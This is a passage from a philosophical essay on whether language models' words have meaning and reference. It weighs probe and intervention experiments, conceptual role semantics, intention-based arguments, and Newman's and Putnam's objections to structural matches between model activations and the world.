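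Support for any richer kind of understanding depends on further results or on a choice of theory. Experiments can test coherence and planning, and current models already behave better in these respects than the models whose internals researchers have studied most closely. Experiments can also partly test grasp of reasons, once someone specifies which states and which explanations would count. But if understanding requires Searle's causal powers or a place in a human practice, the experiments on the chest would not settle the question even if they succeeded completely.

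## Do these findings show that a model's words have meaning?

A model's internal states could always match what is in a chest while the model misused the word "empty", for example by writing it whenever the lid is shut. A probe for the contents would still work perfectly, because it detects what the model represents about the chest and doesn't test how the model uses the word. In the story about the key, the sentence that leaves the chest empty ("You pick up the key") doesn't contain the word "empty".

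Decoding a fact about a situation from a model's internal states is different from showing what a word means. To study the word "empty", researchers would have to find out how reading it changes those states, and how the states lead the model to write "empty" rather than "full" or "closed". Whether this would show that the word has meaning depends on where meaning comes from. Philosophers have traced meaning to a word's role in reasoning, its users' intentions, and a community's conventions.

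### Meaning as a role in reasoning

*Conceptual role semantics* is the theory that a word's meaning comes from its place in a network of inferences and associations with other words. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) defines an expression's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other expressions to connect what a thinker senses with what the thinker does. A word's role is what it contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

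In one of Block's examples, an arrow inside a system joins the sentences "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if ... then" provided it has the right effects. When the system contains "Felix is a cat", it tends to write "Felix is an animal". When it contains "Felix is not an animal", it tends to write "Felix is not a cat". When the question is whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for "Felix is a cat".

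Conceptual role semantics suits words that people learn together. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, points out that nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" without using other words from the same group. Students learn these terms by solving problems with them.

Piantadosi and Hill apply the theory to language models, using "postage stamp" as one example. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones, so no list of familiar stamps could determine what the term means. Stamps share a role, which is that someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

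If meaning lies in relations among internal states, researchers have to examine those states to find out what a model's words mean, because its training data, architecture and objective are not enough to determine it. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn these relations from text because people's own concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They consider it an empirical question whether a given model has learned the relations.

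Much of the evidence they cite concerns similarity, such as Abdou and colleagues' finding about colour words, or the finding that word vectors can be ordered from "small" to "big". But similarity is a weak guide to inference. "Empty" and "full" appear in many of the same contexts, so a model may give them similar vectors, even though something full can't be empty. Evidence about conceptual role has to show which inferences the model makes.

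### What follows from "empty"

Anyone who knows the word "empty" accepts some inferences about an empty chest and rejects others. The table lists five of these inferences, with experiments that could test whether a model treats them the same way.

| Inference | What a probe could check | What an intervention could check |
|---|---|---|
| If the chest is empty, the key is not in it | After reading "empty", the model has no state that places the key in the chest | Changing the state to "holds the key" makes the model answer that the key is there |
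| If the chest held only a key and you took it, the chest is empty | The model's state matches the one it has after reading "the chest is empty" | Removing the record of the taking stops the model from writing "empty" |
| If the chest is empty, you can't take anything out of it | Nothing directly, since this concerns what the model writes next | Setting the state to "empty" stops the model from suggesting that the player take something |
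| If you put a coin in an empty chest, it is no longer empty | The state changes once the coin goes in | A chest that researchers have set to "empty" stops counting as empty after the coin goes in |
| An empty chest need not be open | The states for the contents and the lid can vary separately | Changing the contents leaves the model's answers about the lid alone |

Li and colleagues' intervention on the beakers tested the inference that nobody can pour from a drained beaker, which is similar to the third inference. Its success supports only this one inference about one kind of container.

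Researchers can use a probe to find the states that an inference should connect, but they need an intervention to show that one state leads to another. They would also need to show that the states are connected to the word. They could replace "empty" with "full" or "closed" in an otherwise identical story and check that the right state changes. Then they could change the state and check that the model outputs a different word. The same tests should work when "empty" describes a bottle or a theatre, but not when it describes a promise, because the word is then figurative.

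Piantadosi and Hill's remark about credit cards suggests a harder test. A story could stipulate that people in one kingdom call a chest "empty" if it holds nothing but copper. A reader who accepts this will now infer both that a chest with one copper coin counts as empty and that you can take something out of an empty chest. If a model's states and answers all shifted in this way, that would be good evidence of a connected role. If the model changed only its answers to questions that closely resembled the stipulation, it would seem to have a collection of separate habits.

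### Could word statistics explain it?

Millière and Buckner think the most serious doubt is whether the correlations a model learns are inferences or only imitate them. For example, in many stories, a character who finds an empty chest sighs or curses. A model could continue such a story well because these words often occur together, without inferring that anyone has lost anything. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) doubt that the theory applies to language models, because the patterns inside these models do not resemble the processing the theory describes.

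According to Millière and Buckner, Titus argued more broadly in 2024 that the best explanation of a model's behaviour is that it is sensitive to the statistical properties of text, not to its meaning. This explanation works well when simple statistics account for a result, as word counts nearly did for the colours.

To find evidence that a model uses more than simple associations between words, researchers need cases where the statistics and the meaning support different answers. "You move the key from the chest to the box" contains the same words as "You move the key from the box to the chest", so counting words cannot show where the key ends up. Researchers could also make the wrong answer more familiar by mentioning the chest and the key together many times before somebody quietly moves the key. If the model's internal state tracks the key's location, and changing that state changes the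 answer, then simple word associations explain little. Oh and Demberg's results on swapped boxes already suggest this, because the models used procedures that select a position regardless of which object the text names there.

Titus could reply that these procedures are also sensitive to statistical properties, only more complicated ones. But the rules for using "empty" are regularities in text. If every regularity counts as statistical, the statistical explanation would fit even a model that followed all the inferences in the table, and no experiment could count against it. To be testable, the explanation has to specify the statistics in advance and predict the model's mistakes better than an explanation in terms of inference does.

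Millière and Buckner raise another worry, that a model's correlations may lack *normative force*. People ought to draw certain inferences, and they make a mistake if they don't. Tang and colleagues found that their models sometimes treated an object removed from one box as gone from every box. The models might have been wrong about the boxes, or they might have been using "contains" correctly in their own strange sense. We can't tell which from how the models use the word, because that use includes the supposed mistake.

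The same puzzle arises for people. Block uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who says that 57 + 65 is 5. This person may have added wrongly, or may use "+" to mean an odd function that matches addition for every sum except this one. Some philosophers try to settle what the speaker means by considering how the speaker would correct earlier answers. Others consider an idealised version of the symbol's role that leaves out errors, much as physicists describe falling bodies without air resistance. Either reply could apply to a language model. Since people face the puzzle too, it is hardly a reason to deny meaning to models alone.

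### Holism, truth and the senses

Someone who fears tigers will infer "dangerous" from "tiger", while someone who has met only tame ones may not. If every inference contributes to meaning, the two mean different things by the word, and each round of training changes the meaning of every word in a model. Philosophers call this problem *holism*. Defenders of conceptual role can count only certain inferences, such as the one from "tiger" to "animal", but they disagree about how to choose them. Block prefers to ask how similar two meanings are, and in how many respects, rather than whether they are the same. This suits experiments on models, which can measure how many inferences about "empty" a model follows, but the results will then show only how closely the model's meaning for "empty" resembles ours.

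Another objection is that inferences lead only from words to more words. The philosopher Jerry Fodor mocked the idea that the question "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" might mean an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a library book, a search that never reaches Napoleon. Block answers with a two-factor theory. A word's role in reasoning helps explain what people think and do, while a separate relation to the world determines what the word applies to and when sentences containing it are true.

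Block illustrates the difference with Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different liquid fills its rivers. Its inhabitants call that liquid "water" and reason about it as we do about ours. The word has the same role on both planets but applies to different liquids. On this theory, the experiments on language models provide evidence only about the role. Block allows that a role might help to determine meaning without being a kind of meaning itself, and he considers this mostly a question of terminology. But the question matters to the meaning claim, because someone who thinks a sentence has no meaning until something determines when it is true will not accept evidence about inferences alone.

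Block's definition also connects a word's role with the senses and with action. A person who knows the word "empty" can look into a chest or notice that it is oddly light, but a model that has only received text cannot. Piantadosi and Hill reply that such a model's concept is poorer but still a concept. People had a meaningful word "water" long before they learned that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched a role the word already had. The objection is also weaker for the many current models that take images and operate computers, although most world-model findings come from models that did neither.

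Fodor argued against conceptual role semantics with the case of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age. He held that she could mean what anyone else means by "Water tastes great", even though her thoughts had different links to the senses. Block replies that a two-factor theory can explain this, because her word "water" referred to the same stuff. This reply depends on reference, so defenders of language models can't simply use it to show that a model's words have meaning whether or not they refer. Keller could also touch and taste water, which a language model can't do.

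Block was cautious about extending his theory to machines. In 1986 he said he would settle for an account of human meaning, even if it did not cover meaning in general. So the argument that language models have meaning because they have conceptual roles comes more from Piantadosi and Hill than from Block.

### Does a world model guarantee inferential meaning?

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) turns the link between world models and meaning into a test. He distinguishes *inferential semantics*, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, from *referential semantics*, or how text relates to the world. He finds five positions in the debate.

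| Does the model have inferential semantics? | Does it have referential semantics? | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Searle, Bender and Koller |
| Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Yes | Yes, because of its world model | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Yes | Yes, because of its links to human speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald |
| Yes | Only if it is a chatbot trained on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

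Søgaard himself defends a sixth position, that models have both kinds of semantics and that both world models and links to speakers contribute to reference. He counts Titus among those who deny that models have any semantics. But he suspects that people who take this view accept that models can draw inferences and just call this ability syntax. He thinks they could deny inferential semantics altogether only by claiming that models have memorised every inference, which models are too small to do.

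He counts a language model as having inferential semantics if and only if it has learned a world model. He defines a world model as something that can be drawn as a graph, with points for concepts and links for the relations between them. For example, to infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, a system must have a link from "car" to "vehicle". The graph must cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, and people must be able to recognise some of its relations.

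Most world-model findings do not meet this standard. Othello-GPT's representation of the board includes no everyday concepts. The beaker experiments show that a model recorded what was in each beaker at the end of a text, whereas Søgaard's graph would record what beakers are and what it means for one to be empty. The findings about colours and places come closer because they concern lasting relations between many words, but each covers only a small part of the graph.

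The two halves of the test also need separate arguments. One is that a world model is enough for inferential semantics. Søgaard counts WordNet, a database that links words to related words, as a possible world model. WordNet contains the information that cars are vehicles, but it infers nothing until somebody queries it. A language model could similarly contain a graph that a probe can read but that its later layers don't use, as may have happened with the boards in the chess networks. The test should therefore require that the model use the graph to draw its inferences, which interventions could check.

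The claim that inferential semantics requires a world model has a different weakness. A small model trained only on stories about chests might always use "empty", "full" and "open" correctly but have learned nothing else. Its graph would be far too small to pass Søgaard's test, yet it seems arbitrary to deny that these three words have an inferential meaning in the model. Søgaard could reply that the test applies to whole models, not single words, but then passing it would not show which of a model's words have meaning.

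Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in a table of every possible exchange. Its replies could respect every inference without any graph. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ from this machine because they produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount. Broad skill at inference in actual models therefore plausibly depends on something like Søgaard's graph, but this is because of how the models work, not because of what inferential meaning is.

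Even a correct test might be hard to apply. Søgaard admits that a model distinguishing verbs from nouns can look very much like one distinguishing processes from things.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, so skill at inference is not enough. They also argue that language models cannot have these intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing.

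Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners reasonably understood it differently. Intentions also seem to help determine what "Malik is quite tall" means. If Malik is five, the sentence may be true only if the speaker means tall for his age.

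These examples involve ambiguous words or words that depend on context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. On their view, a speaker has to select one set of conventions, which requires beliefs about what words mean and an intention to express something.

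The beliefs and intentions need not be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to communicate that an animal is stuck in the window if she says so because she thinks it is stuck there. This modest requirement makes the claim about models partly testable by experiment.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely mainly on how models are built and trained. They say that tokens often do not match units of meaning, that "bat" is encoded as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, and that training rewards only predicting tokens. But the vector for "bat" is the same only at the start, before attention adjusts it to its context, and the training objective does not fully describe what a trained network does.

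These replies don't answer their more general point, which is that the vectors could be interpreted in endlessly many ways however much they change, so something must make one interpretation correct. Theories of representation try to explain what that is, for example by appealing to what training selected a state to do. If such a theory works for language models, the case against implicit intentions loses its main support.

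### From a record to a message

Suppose a model does represent the chest as empty. Interventions can show that this representation helps explain what the model writes, which is part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. But the representation does not by itself show that the model intends to say that the chest is empty. The same representation might lead the model to write "You close the lid and walk away", which does not mention that the chest is empty. And if a user asks the model to write a dishonest merchant's lines, it may write that the chest is full of gold while still representing it as empty.

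An intention to say something therefore requires both a record of the situation and something that selects the message. To look for this selection, researchers could keep the story fixed and ask the model for an honest answer, the merchant's lie, or a description of the door. They could then train a probe to identify the internal state that represents the claim the model is about to make, and change that state. If the model then made a different claim while its record of the chest stayed the same, this would be much better evidence of an intention than the record alone. The research on planning in poems doesn't provide this evidence, because planning a poem is different from choosing what to claim.

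Piantadosi and Hill distinguish *semantic* intent, which a model has if its words come from an internal representation of what they mean, from *pragmatic* intent, which it has if it produces words to achieve something. They argue that models have semantic intent and think they probably also have some pragmatic intent. World-model findings give some support to the claim about semantic intent, at least for sentences that report what an internal state represents. They offer little support for pragmatic intent, which is closer to what Bender and Koller require for meaning.

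Freire and colleagues describe a related dispute. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals and could not take part in a shared activity. Attah replied that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, because they select from a system of possible choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a rich range of possible outputs is enough. This condition does seem too weak, because a program that picks sentences at random also has many possible outputs but no message to convey.

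Some defenders of language models say that a model can defer to the people whose words it learned. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring also requires an intention to use the word as others do. They add that general deference to English speakers would not settle whether "bat" in a given sentence means the animal or the sports equipment.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer conceptual role semantics with the example of the word "and". One may infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and either part from "A and B". A model may follow these rules perfectly, but so does an AND gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both its inputs are on. Nobody thinks the gate means "and". They conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B already express *propositions*, claims that can be true or false, and they think a model's sentences don't express propositions.

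This shows that two rules alone are not enough. But defenders of conceptual role semantics appeal to a whole network of inferences, and an AND gate has no states that track chests, keys and lids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also assume in their answer that a model's sentences express no propositions, which their claim about missing intentions was supposed to establish, so the answer gives little independent reason to reject conceptual role semantics.

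Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. A passer-by may read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it an *ersatz* meaning based on pretence. Readers can learn from such pretence. If a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers naturally choose the interpretation that makes the sentence true and useful. But in their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the chatbot meant.

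### Words that already have a meaning

A language model writes "chest" because English speakers wrote it in the texts the model learned from, whereas the ant's trail only happens to look like English. Borg argued in 2025 that this history is enough to give the model's words meaning. As Millière and Buckner summarise the view, the words have their standing English meaning because the model's use of them defers to the community that gave them this meaning. On this view, the model needs no understanding or intentionality of its own.

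If Borg is right, the claim that a model's words have meaning may hold even if the model has no world model. A crude program that shuffled names in old sentences would print meaningful English, and so would a language model whose internal states recorded nothing about chests. This version of the claim would then not need world-model findings, and they would not support it. Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion about much of what models write, arguing that even new text can inherit meaning from human text.

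Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copy keeps the original's meaning only if the copying process preserves it. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights. They conclude that the meaning of the training text does not affect the model.

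This counts against the idea that a model's internal states alone give its words their English meanings. It is a weaker objection to Borg's view, on which history matters too. A photocopier works the same way whether the page is in English or English*, yet each copy keeps the meaning of its original. Defenders of public meaning can say the same of the two models. The objection is stronger when a model combines words into new sentences, because a photocopier doesn't do that. But English also has rules for combining words, which people can use to work out what a sentence means in English, whoever or whatever produced it.

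Other theories of public meaning give world models a larger role. Grindrod applies the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, on which words have functions and perform them by matching states of affairs. According to Freire and colleagues, he argues that models produce words by exploiting a match between their internal states and the world. World-model findings could support that claim, whereas they are irrelevant on Borg's view. Freire and colleagues add that even if Grindrod is right, it does not follow that models use the match intentionally or have minds.

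The necessary intentions might also belong to other people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's sentences can be meaningful and true or false even though its uses of names are not part of the chains of communication that connect human speakers. It appeals to the intentions behind the model's design to explain this. Those intentions could explain why the output counts as English, but it is harder to see how they could determine what a particular sentence means, since the designers never considered that sentence.

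The public meanings of words don't always determine which reading of a sentence is correct. In "You take the key from the chest, and now it is empty", the word "chest" can mean a box or part of the body, and the rules of English don't determine what "it" refers to. When a person writes this sentence, their intention can settle both. When a model writes it, the words may have their public meanings even though nothing has settled which reading is correct.

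A model's internal states might select the reading of a pronoun. Researchers could test whether the state for "it" is linked to the chest or to the key, and whether changing the link changes how the story continues. If the model writes about refilling the key after the link is switched from the chest to the key, the state was guiding its use of the pronoun. Someone who thinks only a speaker's intention can select a reading would still ask whether the state counts as an intention.

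## Can a matching structure fix which objects the words refer to?

Even if a model's internal state settles that "it" stands for the chest and not the key, the word doesn't refer to an actual chest, because the room in TextWorld is made up.

An orderly map inside a language model is not enough to show that the names on it refer to real places. Louwerse and Benesh recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, so a language model could plausibly learn that layout too. A probe of the model's activations might then produce a map as orderly as one of France, even though Mordor is not a real place. Some philosophers hold that "Mordor" refers to something Tolkien created, but they do not mean a region of the actual world.

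Real cities and colours give the model's internal states something to match. Some defenders of language models argue that this match is enough to make the states refer to those things. On this view, the model's state for "Paris" refers to Paris because it is related to the states for "Lyon" and "Lille" much as Paris is related to Lyon and Lille. If this worked, a model could refer to cities after learning only from text, without seeing anything or talking to anyone. The standard objection, which dates from 1928, is that such matches are too easy to find.

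### Four points and four towns

Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about them.

On the definition they shared, two collections have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation *R* holds between two members of the first exactly when a relation *S* holds between their partners in the second. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The people and the dots have the same structure, even though knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

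However, we can define *S* to fit any one-to-one pairing of points with objects. Take four points in a model's activations, numbered 1 to 4, where the neighbouring pairs are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. Now take four towns, Ashby, Barton, Corby and Denby. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the points with the towns. For any pairing *f*, let *S* hold between the towns *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) whenever the points *x* and *y* are neighbours. If *f* takes the points in order to Ashby, Barton, Corby and Denby, then *S* links Ashby with Barton, Barton with Corby, Corby with Denby, and Denby with Ashby. If *f* swaps Barton and Corby, then *S* links Ashby with Corby, Corby with Barton, Barton with Denby, and Denby with Ashby. The structures match perfectly under both pairings, and would under the other 22, because the match depends only on the number of towns.

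Newman concluded that if we know only that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure, we know nothing important about the collection except how many members it has.

Newman also considered the objection that *S* is just a list of pairs, not a real relation. He named four objects *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and looked for a relation that links the first to each of the others. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and though trivial, it is more than a list. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that the structure of the world comes from an *important* relation, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they link.

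Researchers who study language models know more than that. Gurnee and Tegmark chose latitude and longitude before they trained their probes, rather than searching for any relation among cities that would fit the activations. They still faced a technical problem similar to Newman's. If four activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any four positions on Earth, including the wrong ones. A probe that fits only the places in its training data may therefore reveal no real match. But a probe trained on scrambled coordinates will not predict where a new place is, so success on new places is evidence of a match that the researchers did not create.

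Choosing the relation in advance also leaves fewer ways to pair the points with the towns, as when the distances between the points must be proportional to the distances between the towns.

| What the pairing must preserve | The four towns | Pairings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A relation that anyone may define afterwards | Any layout | 24 |
| Distances | A square | 8 |
| Distances | A rectangle that is not a square | 4 |
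| Whether a town is on the coast | Two on the coast, two inland | 4 |
| Distances | An irregular quadrilateral with no symmetry | 1 |

The square allows eight pairings because it looks the same after any quarter-turn, with or without a flip first. Othello-GPT is a real example of this ambiguity. The four starting discs on an Othello board look the same after a half-turn or a flip across either long diagonal, and each of these changes turns every legal game into another legal game. The random games in the network's training data therefore fit four ways of assigning names such as "C5" to the squares of a physical board.

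An irregular layout leaves a single pairing only if somebody has already chosen these four towns. If four towns in another country have the same layout, each point matches one town in each country, and the distances don't determine which town it refers to.

When a model's activations match tens of thousands of places, a second set of places on Earth is unlikely to match them as closely. But the dots on a printed map match the activations about as well as the places do, and so do the coordinates themselves. In a passage that Newman quotes, Russell points out that a geometry with numerical coordinates can be read as a theory about sets of numbers. Any match between a model's activations and the world is also a match between its activations and an atlas, and the distances cannot determine which of the two its place names refer to. Requiring the model to exploit the correspondence as well could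 decide between them, but only if the model's success depends on one and not the other.

### Swapping cats and dogs

Hilary Putnam raised the same problem about language in general. In *Realism and Reason* (Putnam 1977), he imagines a scientific theory that is consistent, elegant, right in all its predictions and ideal in every other way we could check. By a theorem of logic, a consistent theory has a *model* in the mathematician's sense, which is a collection of objects that makes its sentences true. Putnam takes a model with as many objects as the world has, pairs its objects one to one with the things in the world, and uses the pairing to define what each word applies to. Interpreted this way, the theory is true of the world. Unless something rules out this interpretation, it is hard to see how an ideal theory could be false.

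A simpler version appears in *Models and Reality* (Putnam 1980). Let "cat" apply to dogs and "dog" apply to cats, and adjust every other word so that each sentence stays true or false as before. The towns show how the adjustment works. Let *f* swap Ashby with Corby and leave everything else alone. On the new interpretation, a name that used to refer to *a* refers to *f*(*a*), so "Ashby" now refers to Corby. "North of" used to apply to a set of pairs *R*. It now applies to *f*(*R*), the set that results from replacing both members of each pair by their partners under *f*. A sentence such as "Ashby is north of Barton" then keeps its truth value, because

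(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) is in *f*(*R*) exactly when (*a*, *b*) is in *R*.

This matters for models that learn only from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a community whose English has different meanings from ours. A model could be trained on the same sentences, and end up with the same weights, whichever meanings the words had.

Putnam discusses a system much like a language model. Some psychologists thought of the brain as a computer that builds a representation of its surroundings by computing in an inner language, "mentalese". Putnam objects that if the program for using mentalese deals only with what is inside the computer, it is unclear how mentalese terms could apply to things outside it.

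But Putnam was writing about people, and his argument applies even to a speaker whose sentences agree with everything anyone will ever observe. It therefore cannot by itself show that people's words refer while a model's words do not. Putnam blamed the assumption that a language could be in full use and still lack an interpretation, rather than concluding that "cat" fails to refer to cats. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," he wrote. He came to prefer the view that understanding a sentence means having mastered ways of verifying it. A person can verify "There is a cat on the mat" by looking, which a text-only model cannot do. Someone who accepts Putnam's solution would therefore have to ask how much a model's use of words has in common with ours, and a matching structure is only part of the answer.

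Many philosophers think causes rule out the swapped interpretation, since cats led people to say "cat". Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". One could reinterpret the word "causes" too, and the theory would still be true.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces the argument back to Newman and rejects this last step. The requirement is that an interpretation *conform* to the causal facts themselves, and it can fail to do so even if it makes every sentence about causes true. If the people of Ashby brought the name "Ashby" into use for their town, an interpretation on which it refers to Corby does not meet the requirement, whatever anyone says about causation.

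Lewis favoured a different requirement, on the things that words might refer to. Things and classes are better candidates for reference when their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. One can treat the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe as a single object, but that object is a poor candidate. The best interpretation uses good candidates as far as possible while still making most of the theory true.

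This counts heavily against swapping Ashby and Corby, because the adjusted relation for "north of" ignores where the towns are. It doesn't count against choosing four other towns with the same layout, because they are still towns and the relation among them is still ordinary distance. Both interpretations use equally good candidates, so we need something besides the quality of the match to choose between them, such as a causal connection with one set of towns.

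### A measure fixed in advance

Søgaard thinks that defenders of world models can refute Newman. One reason is that the measure of similarity between a language model's vectors is fixed. Researchers usually use the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Nobody can redefine it afterwards to make a bad match look good. Another reason is that people must be able to recognise some of the relations in a world model, as Søgaard defines it. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is hardly what he has in mind. He adds that the match in actual models is looser than a perfect one-to-one correspondence, so objections to perfect correspondences don't carry over.

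The fixed measure and the recognisable relations answer Newman's original point well by narrowing the 24 pairings towards one. But they cannot distinguish two sets of towns with the same layout, because the measure and the relation are the same for both. The people who recognise the relations also already know what "north of" refers to. That knowledge lets a researcher label a direction in the activations "north", but it does not explain what makes the direction about north for the model. A looser match makes the problem worse, since more collections will fit it.

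### Translation without a dictionary

Søgaard also argues from experiments in which researchers line up the vectors of separate models. Suppose the vectors for four English words form an irregular quadrilateral, and the vectors for four German words form the same shape in a model trained on German. Someone who knows neither language could lay one shape over the other and read off the translations. Researchers have done this for large vocabularies. They first relied on a few known translations, such as the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words, but later needed none.

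His conclusion about reference is that language models must have learned more than syntax or how pieces of text relate to one another. He reasons that researchers could not otherwise have extracted a dictionary in this way.

The first premise is doubtful. English speakers infer "animal" from "dog", and German speakers infer "Tier" from "Hund". If the two networks of inferences are similar, then vectors that record only those inferences will have similar shapes, and a program could match them. Someone who thinks models have inferential meaning but no reference should therefore expect the same result.

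In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with models that turn a whole passage, rather than a single word, into one vector, called an embedding. They trained a translator, vec2vec, on embeddings of a million passages from each of two models, with no passage in common. They also trained a second network to distinguish the translated vectors from the target model's real ones, and trained the translator to make that network misclassify them. The training also penalises the translator if a vector changes when translated into the other model's space and back, or if translation changes the similarities between passages.

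To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated the vector of a new passage and looked for the closest of 8,192 vectors in the target model. When the new passages came from the same source as the training passages, the closest vector belonged to the same passage in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Random guessing would almost never find the right vector. On hospital patients' records, the accuracy fell to 1% for one pair of models. It stayed at 100% for another pair, but those two models were so alike that their vectors for passages from the original source matched without any translation. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs.

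Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, and both models matched here learned from text. The results show that text models arrange passages in much the same way, but not whether that arrangement comes from the things described or from shared habits of describing them.

### Do images and words converge?

A match with images would be better evidence, because what a photograph shows depends on what was in front of the camera. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They called this the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" and supported it with evidence that more capable language models match vision models more closely.

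Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested that evidence on more data. The measure compares a vision model with a language model on captioned images. For each image, it takes the ten most similar images according to the vision model, and the ten captions closest to the image's own caption according to the language model. The score is the share of those ten images whose captions are also among the ten captions.

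When the researchers searched among 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had, the average score was 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. When they searched among 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance for a set that large, but it means most pairs of lists had nothing in common. Pairs of models that both learned from images, or both from text, showed no such drop.

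This appears to happen because a small collection contains few close neighbours. If the collection has only one other picture of a car, both models will choose that one. In a large collection, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement held steady if the lists of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1%. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not a fine-grained arrangement. Neither newer, stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

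A match that separates cars from dogs but not one car from another cannot determine which car a phrase refers to. Similarly, correctly grouping the two coastal and two inland towns still left four possible pairings. Despite the low scores, both models might record fine details such as a car's make and angle, but weight them differently. A probe trained on one feature at a time might then find a good match that the similarity measure misses.

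Other work gives more support to convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models trained separately converge on distinctions, including subtle ones, that fit human judgements. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) finds that the degree of convergence depends heavily on the images. The match between vision and language models was up to twice as strong for images that several vision models represent in similar ways as for randomly selected images.

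Even a good match might have an explanation other than convergence on reality. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) start from the biological idea of an *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. A bee's *Umwelt*, for example, includes ultraviolet light but not red light. They argue that networks and brains come to resemble each other where their data, goals and limitations overlap, and differ elsewhere without either being wrong. On this account, language and vision models resemble each other because they have to draw many of the same broad distinctions.

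This undermines the idea that every capable system converges on one best representation, but the parts that systems share could still be about things outside them. Bosch and colleagues themselves point out that echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all indicate a solid obstacle. Representations based on these different senses may overlap partly because such obstacles exist.

### Weak and strong reference

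Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of reference that alignment might establish. *Weak* reference connects words with some representation of the world, such as a vision model's vectors or recordings of brain activity, while *strong* reference connects them with the world itself. He claims experimental support only for the weak kind, and notes that people, too, generally access things through representations of them.

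Alignment is good evidence for weak reference because it measures something close to it. If a simple map sends a language model's vector for "dog" to the region where a vision model places pictures of dogs, the word has a place in a representation of the world. That place is more precise when the match preserves more fine detail.

If the word "dog" matches pictures that dogs caused, it doesn't follow that the word refers to dogs. Suppose a vision model learns from photographs of Ashby, Barton, Corby and Denby, and a language model learns only from texts about the four towns abroad that have the same layout. If the towns are alike in other ways too, an alignment program will pair the words with the photographs without error. But the texts are about the towns abroad. Running the program would not make the names in them refer to Ashby and the rest, and neither would the mere fact that somebody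 could run it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière retell a story from the psychologist Stevan Harnad that makes a similar point. A learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition only leads to more characters. Suppose the learner also has an English dictionary with entries arranged in exactly the same way. With enough patience, the learner could work out which Chinese word goes with which English one, but would still have no idea what either word refers to. An English speaker, who already knows what the English words refer to, would do far better with the same two books.

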